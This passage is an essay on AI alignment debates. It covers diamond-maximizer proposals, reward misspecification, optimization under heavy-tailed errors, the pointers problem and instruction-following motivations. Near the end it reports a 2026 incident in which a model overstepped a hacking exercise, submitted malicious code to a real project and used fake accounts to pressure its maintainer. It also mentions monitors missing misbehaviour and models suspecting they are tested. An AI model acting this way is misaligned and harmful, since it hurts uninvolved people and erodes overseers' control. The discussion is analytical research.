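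The method would need moissanite on the list of objects to penalize, and a better tester than the thermal one. Occasional mistakes would matter less, since Turner expects them to create only weak additional shards. A commenter on the proposal questions whether what the agent learns first matters as much as the proposal assumes. Each update changes a very large network only slightly, so training may strengthen every goal that fits the rewards, rather than mainly the first to form. If so, an early diamond shard would have less of an advantage.

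Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, objected to the proposal in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that a robot trained only to approach diamonds would never learn to think, while training on tasks that require thinking would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world. The agent could also acquire goals about glitter, particular cuts or being near diamonds. When it later resolved the conflicts among these goals, the result might not be about diamonds. People face similar conflicts, and the strength of an urge does not determine whether they will endorse it after thinking it over.

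Turner replied that chess and mazes do require thinking. He agreed that other shards would form and that the diamond shard might not form properly, and he considered the latter the main way the plan could fail. But he argued that if the agent has a strong diamond shard when it begins to resolve conflicts between its shards, that shard should weigh against any resolution that leads to no diamonds. This argument is reasonable for an agent that already cares mostly about diamonds. One commenter doubted that the diamond shard would have that much influence. The parts of an agent that plan and reflect might have developed alongside a shard for power or for science, and might treat the attraction to diamonds as an urge to work around, like a craving for ice cream.

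The commenters also argued over whether people are an encouraging example. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they mostly pursue things that used to go with it, such as food, sex and love. One commenter pointed out that intelligent people still have children. Another answered that people have fewer children as they become richer and more educated, partly because contraception separates sex from reproduction. Both claims are true. An agent whose goals were as far from its training reward as ours are from leaving descendants might still make some diamonds. That would be enough for Turner's purpose, but it would not solve Yudkowsky's original problem, which is to make as many as possible.

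### Connecting the goal by hand

If researchers can find the diamond concept, they could try to connect it to the agent's motivation themselves. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI that learns like a brain, proposed such a plan in 2023. He assumes that one part of the AI produces thoughts and another gives each thought a value, and that these values determine what the AI does. Designers would wait until the AI has learned the concept, find the activations that go with it, and set their value very high. Byrnes's example was "human flourishing", but the method is the same for diamonds.

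In Byrnes's simple model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. Suppose "diamond" has a value of 10 and everything else has a value of 0. If "diamond" makes up half of the thought "a diamond in the safe", that thought has a value of 5. But "a poster of a diamond" may also have a value of 5. He compares the AI to a person who suddenly comes to adore the Moon and might sign up to be an astronaut, but might also collect Moon-themed cards.

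Finding the right activations is also hard. Designers could record what is active when someone in a video says "diamond", but they might get the concept of a person saying the word instead of the concept of a diamond. Byrnes suggests checking when the candidate concept is active and what it connects to, using methods like those researchers use to read concepts from networks.

He has since become less hopeful. In *My AGI safety research*, his end-of-2025 review of his work, he writes that plans of this type have severe problems that may have no solution. His main concern is that the AI continues to learn after designers set the value. The concept can then change or split, as the concept of carbon did when chemists discovered isotopes, and the plan gives designers no control over which part keeps the value.

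Designers could correct the AI by continuing to train it on rewards, but Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that this kind of training tends to fit an agent's motivations to the reward too closely, so that the agent exploits the reward's errors. If the reward includes people's feedback, for example, the agent might force them to give positive feedback. In the diamond case, continued training with the thermal tester could change the AI's goal from diamonds to moissanite.

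Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) makes a similar proposal for an AI that contains a general-purpose search, a process that can look for ways to achieve any goal it is given. Researchers would find this process and the concept they want the AI to pursue, then make that concept the search's goal. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search. The new goal would replace whatever goal training had produced, so nobody would need to predict which goal a reward would produce. He expects researchers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, and often build the goal from several of the AI's concepts.

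*The pointer resolution problem* objects that the AI's concept may exist but be very fuzzy. The bigger dispute is whether there is anything to retarget. A comment under Wentworth's post argues that search alone is too slow, because a system that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It needs shortcuts that suggest a few good plans, and those shortcuts may work for only one goal. For example, the chess program Stockfish combines search with a lot of knowledge about winning. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible, its tables of endgame positions would be useless.

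Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a place is a useful guide wherever that place is. Search processes can also work out such shortcuts themselves, in this case by solving an easier maze without walls. People seem to have a retargetable search too, since an employee can find housing for 13 people one week and ship books abroad the next. The commenter accepted that a system could be built this way but still expected real systems to depend more on what they had trained for.

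Both may be partly right. A robot that has spent years finding diamonds would probably be worse at finding sapphires if researchers changed its goal, but it would still know how to dig. The lost performance might matter to a company with competitors. Wentworth's main worry, however, is that a slightly wrong target could be disastrous in a superintelligence, so he would not want to try the method on one.

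### How exact the match must be

An inexact concept does no harm when the cases it gets wrong never come up. If an agent's concept covers both diamond and moissanite, and it collects stones from a diamond mine, it will bring back diamonds, because natural moissanite is extremely rare. But suppose another agent with the same concept can spend $1,000 on stones, and a diamond costs $10 and a moissanite $1. If it wants as many "diamonds" as possible, it buys 1,000 moissanites and no diamonds. This agent has more options than the first, and it chooses the one where the concept is most wrong.

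Errors can do damage even when they are random. Suppose an agent's score for each plan equals the plan's true value plus an error, and the two are independent normal variables with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a plan scores 4, the value and the error each contribute 2 on average, because they have the same distribution. So on average, the agent gets only half the value indicated by the score. A higher score is still better, since a plan that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5.

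This changes if very large errors are more common. The standard Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve in the middle, but its tails are so heavy that about 6% of errors are larger than 10 in size. A standard normal error is almost never that large.

| Score | Expected true value with normal errors | Expected true value with Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

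With Cauchy errors, choosing plans with higher and higher scores eventually makes the expected result worse. A score of 100 is almost certainly due mostly to error, because an error near 100 is only rare, while a true value near 100 is practically impossible. The result depends on how heavy the errors' tails are compared with those of the true values. If true values followed the same Cauchy distribution as the errors, a plan with a score of 4 would again be worth 2 on average, by the same argument.

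Nobody knows which of these pictures fits a learned concept of diamond. Ordinary measurement errors, such as a slightly wrong estimate of a stone's weight, are probably closer to the normal case. A network's concept might also respond very strongly to a strange pattern that no diamond has. If an agent considers enough possible objects, the one that activates its concept most strongly could be one with such a pattern.

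Turner replies that a sensible agent would not look for a plan that fools its own diamond concept. A note to the diamond proposal gives the example of someone who likes spending time with friends. She could look for the plan that would make her future self feel most strongly that she was with them, but she can predict that it would end in a daydream with no friends present. That plan is bad by her current values, so she doesn't pursue it. An agent that values diamonds would likewise reject such a plan, just as Demski's agents have no reason to tamper with their scorer. Byrnes makes the same argument about the Moon lover, who would not alter her own mind to mistake a paper circle on the ceiling for the Moon.

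Turner contrasts an agent that cares about diamonds with one whose goal is a high evaluation. The second agent would look for mistakes in the evaluation. The first, if it considers a handful of ordinary plans, will sometimes overrate one, but only by accident.

This is a good answer to the worry about deliberate self-deception, but picking the highest-scoring of many options favours overrated ones even if the agent isn't looking for them. With normal errors, the highest-scoring of three plans has an average score of 1.20 and an average true value of 0.60, an overestimate of 0.60. For the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29, an overestimate of 2.29. An agent that considers fewer plans typically overestimates its choice by less, but it also finds fewer good plans.

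The reply also assumes that the agent's current concept is the right one. An agent that values "pretty, transparent rocks" can be honest with itself and still fill the world with clear quartz. Critics of Turner's argument have also described an agent with a good concept of diamond that runs many factories and discovers a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. At that scale even a tiny saving matters a lot, so the agent has a strong reason to work out how much impurity a diamond can contain. It isn't trying to fool itself, but its search for more efficient methods keeps leading it to borderline stones, and the rewards it trained on may never have determined whether those count as diamonds.

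## Whether the harder part is finding the concept or getting it pursued

An agent that delivers moissanite when someone asks for diamonds may have the wrong concept of diamond, or it may have the right one and pursue something else. Alignment researchers disagree about which failure is harder to prevent and about which cases count as which failure.

### An alien who understands happiness

In 2020 the alignment researcher Richard Ngo commented on Wentworth's post about the pointers problem. Ngo asked why the problem would not be solved by a very capable AI, since it would probably know what people mean by their English words. Wentworth replied with the example of an AI trained to maximize how often he presses a button. He promises to press it if the AI gives him a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he has in mind and still give him a design with side effects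 that he won't notice until he has pressed the button.

Ngo agreed, but called this a different problem. The pointer problem, as he understood it, is to find the variables in the AI's model that match a person's concept, and an English sentence can do that. The motivation problem is to make the AI care about those variables. You could talk to an alien about happiness until you both agreed on what the word refers to, and the alien might still not care whether people are happy. That differs from the case of a child who believes in ghosts, where the word "ghost" has no referent.

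Wentworth answered that it isn't enough for the right variables to exist in the AI's model. People have to know which ones they are or have some other way to single them out. Ngo then imagined four aliens:

- Alien A obeys any command it understands.
- Alien B can learn to obey from rewards.
- Alien C will acquire human values only through brain surgery.
- Alien D will acquire them only after thousands of years of selective breeding.

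Ngo argued that if a "pointer" is whatever gets an AI to act, then what counts as a pointer depends on how that AI's motivation works, and the word starts to cover a whole plan for alignment. A precise sentence might be enough for one AI, a few labelled examples for another, and a particular cluster of neurons for a third.

Wentworth thought the aliens had more in common than that. In each case, someone has to specify what they mean well enough that the specification would work if the AI could be made to follow it. A command to alien A has to mention everything the speaker cares about that the alien wouldn't guess. The rewards for alien B must go to the intended thing and leave no loopholes, and the same applies to breeding alien D. Alien C's surgeon has to find the neurons for the right concept and make sure the match is robust.

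Much of this dispute is about terminology. If people reward alien B for stones that pass a thermal tester, Wentworth would say that they have pointed at moissanite as well as diamond. Ngo could say that the alien knows what a diamond is but has learned to want something else. Both would expect the alien to deliver moissanite, and neither would expect teaching it English to change that.

Adam Shimi, another commenter, objected that Ngo had asserted, without arguing for it, that English sentences would find the right variables. An AI's concept of a fusion generator might leave out most practical details and keep only what makes fusion efficient, while Shimi's own concept included safety guidelines. Such an AI could build a dangerous generator even if it wanted only to do as it was told. The same word can go with different concepts, as when physicists kept words such as "gravity" while their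 theories of it changed.

A later commenter on the discussion thought the problem of telling a machine what we mean had more or less been solved. Language models can already control a robot, and when someone asks such a robot to pass the butter, it passes the butter on the table and doesn't look for butter elsewhere.

### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett made a more careful argument from language models in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He addressed it to Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began working on alignment long before language models. Some readers thought he was accusing the three of having expected AIs to misunderstand human values, but he explicitly denied making that accusation. His argument separates three achievements.

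1. An AI understands human values, in the sense that the information is somewhere inside it.
2. People have an explicit function, which they can consult, that says how good any outcome is. Barnett calls the task of producing it the value identification problem.
3. An AI cares about bringing about outcomes that the function rates highly.

Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected the first to come with intelligence and the third to be hard, but he claims that it also expected the second to be hard. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a building, but he actually wants her to be alive and unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom fills a cauldron until the room floods. He explained that Mickey's instructions had left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares also treated choosing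 the right objective and getting a machine to pursue it as separate tasks that both needed work.

GPT-4 handles such cases easily. When asked, it answers that a rescued mother should not have burns and that a cauldron should not overflow. Barnett thinks it matters that people can see these answers, because an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing. He concluded that GPT-4 was approaching a solution to the second problem, at about the level of an average person, and that later models able to handle pictures and sound could serve as a "human value function". The third problem would remain, but if MIRI had expected two hard problems and one was turning out to be easier, it should be more optimistic than before.

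Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He distinguished between getting something into an AI's predictions and getting it into its preferences. He argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes shaping the preferences harder, since developers have to get more information through a process they don't control well. He also doubted that a model of how people talk about morality should be put in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give it goals such as having little impact on the world, which he said are not everyday human values and so are missing from the training data. A commenter objected that people do write about such goals.

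In remarks that Barnett quotes, Soares recalled people arguing that an AI could of course learn what it needed to know about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. Soares has long held that most of the difficulty is in aiming a powerful AI at anything at all.

Bensinger asked how anyone would use GPT-4's answers. One commenter had summed up Barnett's case by saying that a program no longer needs a long description of human values, because it can contain a short instruction to call GPT and ask what is good. Bensinger pointed out that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short. Others thought this comparison was unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could follow all of an AI's reasoning and check every step.

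Another commenter suggested measuring how complicated a goal is relative to what the AI already knows. If its model contains about a million concepts, picking out any one of them takes only 20 yes-or-no choices, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Specifying "diamond" then takes no more choices than specifying a much simpler concept. But "stones that pass the tester" may take just as few, which leaves open which of these easily specified goals training will select.

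Barnett is right that answers people can consult are more useful than knowledge they can't extract from a network. But the function he describes judges descriptions in words or pictures, while Arbital's version of the problem, which he quotes, asks for a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe. To use GPT-4 instead, someone has to translate the physical results of a plan into words or pictures, and GPT-4's sensible judgements about English sentences don't provide that translation. If someone has fooled the vault's camera, a description based on the video will be wrong, and GPT-4 will approve anyway.

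### Two meanings of "human values"

The two sides also seem to mean different things by "human values". Barnett means the judgements that ordinary people make now. He reads Yudkowsky's essay the same way, because it describes a person's values as all the judgements that person would make and says that a finite message could contain them.

Yudkowsky has also proposed a more ambitious target, called coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Matching an average person's judgement would not meet this target, because average people make judgements they would later take back. Barnett treats the proposal as something to hope for in an ideal world. He quotes Yudkowsky's statement that calling alignment difficult means that even an AI that doesn't kill everyone is too much to expect from current techniques.

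For example, a customer may say today that any diamond will do, but on reflection refuse one made of carbon-14. A language model can give the first answer and may well predict the second, since people have written a lot about radioactivity. But for a question nobody has considered, there is no record of what people concluded and no easy way to check the model's prediction.

GPT-4 is therefore good evidence about values in the first sense but much weaker evidence about values in the second. Which sense matters depends on what the AI will do. An AI that buys stones for a jeweller can rely on today's judgements and occasionally ask a question. An AI that nobody can correct would have to be right about cases people haven't thought about yet.

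### Goals that don't have to be exactly right

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, and that very capable AIs of this kind would be catastrophic. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the strange drives quite plausible. He also accepts that extreme pursuit of a slightly wrong long-term goal would leave a world with almost nothing people value. But he thinks developers should avoid building AIs that pursue their own long-term goals in this way, and should aim for AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power.

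Language models learn early what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, and Carlsmith thinks this makes training more likely, though not certain, to build their motivations out of those concepts. Evolution could not build human motivations out of the concept of genetic fitness, because people had no such concept until recently. The fine-tuning experiments also suggest that concepts and motivation are connected, because the concepts a model could use affected what it learned.

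Carlsmith means motivations that apply to actions. An agent that refuses to lie asks whether what it is about to say is a lie. It will refuse even if this leads it to tell five lies next week, because it isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world. Similarly, an AI should ask whether an action follows its instructions, not how to maximize the number of instructions it follows over its lifetime.

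An invented case shows why this could tolerate errors. Suppose an agent can buy diamonds honestly, which is worth 6 to it, or try to steal a whole stockpile, which is worth 10 if it succeeds and −4 if it gets caught. Its aversion to stealing subtracts 3 from the value of trying. If theft works half the time, it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) − 3 = 0, and the agent buys. If theft always works, it is worth 10 − 3 = 7, and the agent steals. Any aversion above 4, whether 5 or 50, would prevent even that. Better locks also help by making theft less likely to succeed, which is why Carlsmith wants to restrict what AIs can do as well as shape what they want. He criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for assuming an AI so dominant that it loses nothing by taking over.

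The category has to be right even if the number is rough. If an agent doesn't count tricking the owner into signing over the stockpile as stealing, its aversion to stealing won't stop it from doing so. Carlsmith discusses this worry, called the nearest unblocked neighbor, and acknowledges that an agent pursuing a goal hard will put pressure on the boundaries of any forbidden category. His approach reduces how much an AI has to get right, but it still depends on identifying what "stealing", "lying" and "shutting down" refer to, just as with "diamond". He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power.

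### What happens when models outgrow their examples

Two essays from 2026 ask whether the good behaviour of current models will last. Bostock (2026), in *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, starts from Anthropic's persona selection model. According to this, a language model first learns to simulate a huge range of characters, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

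Bostock uses an imaginary market, in which traders bet on the next word, to explain the model's success. Traders who predict human writing badly go broke during the first stage of training. When developers later show the model a few examples of a helpful assistant, only traders with fairly human expectations have any money left, and the examples only move that money among them. A little training therefore has a large effect, because "helpful" is already one of the available characters.

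The training data contains no example of a kind superintelligence, so to become one, the model would need concepts that none of its characters ever had. Bostock illustrates this with invented words, asking what a virtuous Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". If people became much more intelligent, they would revise their values through their own kind of learning and reflection. Training a model on huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems is a different process, so Bostock expects the model to end up with different values. Bostock thinks natural latents don't help here, because the theorems require two agents that make the same predictions.

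One commenter pointed out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no examples to follow either, so the comparison is incomplete until someone explains how they would manage without any. Another saw no reason for a model's motivations to change suddenly when it became superintelligent. In this commenter's view, a sincerely kind character would stay kind, and the danger would come from one that had only been pretending. This is a reasonable answer about motivation, but an agent that remains just as kind must still decide what kindness requires in a case that nobody has described.

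Byrnes takes a position between the camps in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026). He sees good reasons to expect a superintelligence to be ruthless and deceptive unless someone finds a new way to prevent it, and good reasons to consider existing methods adequate for current language models and perhaps later ones. These views are consistent because he doesn't expect language models to become superintelligent.

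Byrnes attributes the difference to how a system learns. A model that imitates people can pick up their kindness along with their vocabulary. A system that chooses its actions through rewards or planning will tend to pursue its objective ruthlessly, so that "be helpful" turns into "come across as helpful". Byrnes warns people who work on language models that they may be adding the second kind of learning to the first. A model that keeps gaining knowledge beyond what people wrote needs a standard of success other than imitation, and enough training on that standard will dilute the kindness it picked up.

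He also criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that because current models are obedient in some situations and hostile or bizarre in others, their behavior supports the claim that future models might be badly misaligned, but not that they certainly will be. Developers still have obvious improvements to try, such as fixing the faulty training tasks that reward cheating, or having experts spend hours judging each answer.

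### A model that attacked and said it shouldn't

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left the internet connected and switched off some safety filters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attack failed.

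*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the model knew what it was doing. During long tasks, Mythos 5 periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with software faking the responses from the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

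After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

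This is about as close as anyone has come to Ngo's alien in practice, since a model can give the right answer about harm and then do the harmful thing. But indifference is only one possible explanation. While working, Mythos 5 often decided that the maintainer was a simulated character, for reasons that don't hold up. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. When it made that mistake, the model acted on a different belief from the one it reported when asked. It may also not have considered the harm at all. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

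The replays were simulations, so a model that suspected this was correct, even if its reasons were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it too often suspected that it was in a simulation. They also think the newer Opus 5.5, which never attacked, may have held back partly because it guessed that someone was testing its alignment.

Adding sixteen facts about a real victim stopped none of the attacks, but adding a plain prohibition stopped 88% of them. Mythos 5's behavior seems to have depended much more on its instructions than on its information about the consequences. This is mildly encouraging for Carlsmith's plan to rely on instructions, though 12% of the attacks still went ahead, which is too many for a reliable safeguard.

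The result is also mixed evidence for Barnett's value function. The model's answers were better than its actions, so a program that asked it the question before each step and followed the answer could have prevented many of the simulated attacks. But with the original, unedited summary, the model was much less likely to recognize the harm, so the same check might well have failed to stop the real attack. Järviniemi and colleagues raise a related concern about an earlier incident at Anthropic, in which the company's monitor would probably have missed the misbehaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made it look justified.

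*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. All four had presumably read enough to know that sabotaging a stranger's software is wrong. If so, the differences in their behavior came from something other than whether they had the concept.

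People already agree that it is wrong to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code, and have written about it at length. The incident therefore shows that an AI can fail to act on a familiar concept, but it gives no evidence about whether the model's concept of harm would match ours in a case like Bostock's, which people have no words for.

### What would count against each view

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that people who warn about AI have no standard argument that a critic could answer. Carlsmith similarly complains that people cite a chatbot's bizarre behaviour as a sign that alignment is hard, but seldom treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that it is easy. The table lists results that should make each of the people above less confident, whether or not they have said so.

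| View | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Ngo: plain English can identify the concept | An AI that reliably tries to do as asked still goes wrong because its word covers different things |
| Wentworth: commands, examples and neurons must all single out the intended thing | Agents trained on rewards with known loopholes keep to the intended goal when a loophole would be cheaper |
| Shimi: shared words may hide different concepts | Models trained on very different data agree with people about new cases |
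| Barnett: models can judge outcomes about as well as people | Models approve of bad outcomes that most people would reject, especially when someone searches for such outcomes |
| Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger: making an AI care is the hard part | Highly capable agents keep to their intended goals even when they could safely abandon them |
| Carlsmith: refusing to go rogue needs less exactness than having perfect goals | Agents follow instructions less reliably as they become more capable or meet stranger situations |
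| Bostock: a good character won't grow into a good superintelligence | After long training on rewards, a model's verdicts on new cases still match those people reach on reflection |
| Byrnes: more training on rewards dilutes kindness | Models stay kind through far more of this training |

MIRI's view is the hardest to test safely, because the decisive evidence would come from an AI that could get away with betrayal. Vojta Kovarik, who commented on Barnett's post and shares much of MIRI's view, suggested a smaller test. He thinks current models care about people's preferences to some extent, and that the difficulty is making powerful ones care robustly. He would change his mind somewhat if developers could build a language model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, without separate filters on its inputs or outputs.

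The Mythos 5 incident doesn't refute anyone in the table. It fits Byrnes's prediction that training on tasks will wear away kindness, but Järviniemi and colleagues lacked the training details needed to tell whether this was the cause. It also fits Carlsmith's observation that when current AIs seek power in troubling ways, they mostly do so for recognizable reasons, such as completing a task. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal.

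Testing an agent on unfamiliar cases could help separate the two problems. Researchers could give it stones of a kind that never appeared in its training, ask which ones count as diamonds, and watch which ones it delivers. If it delivers stones that it says are not diamonds, the problem may be its motivation rather than its concept. If its answers and deliveries agree with each other but not with what the person who asked for diamonds meant, the concept is more likely the problem. If its answers keep changing, it may have no definite concept to pursue.
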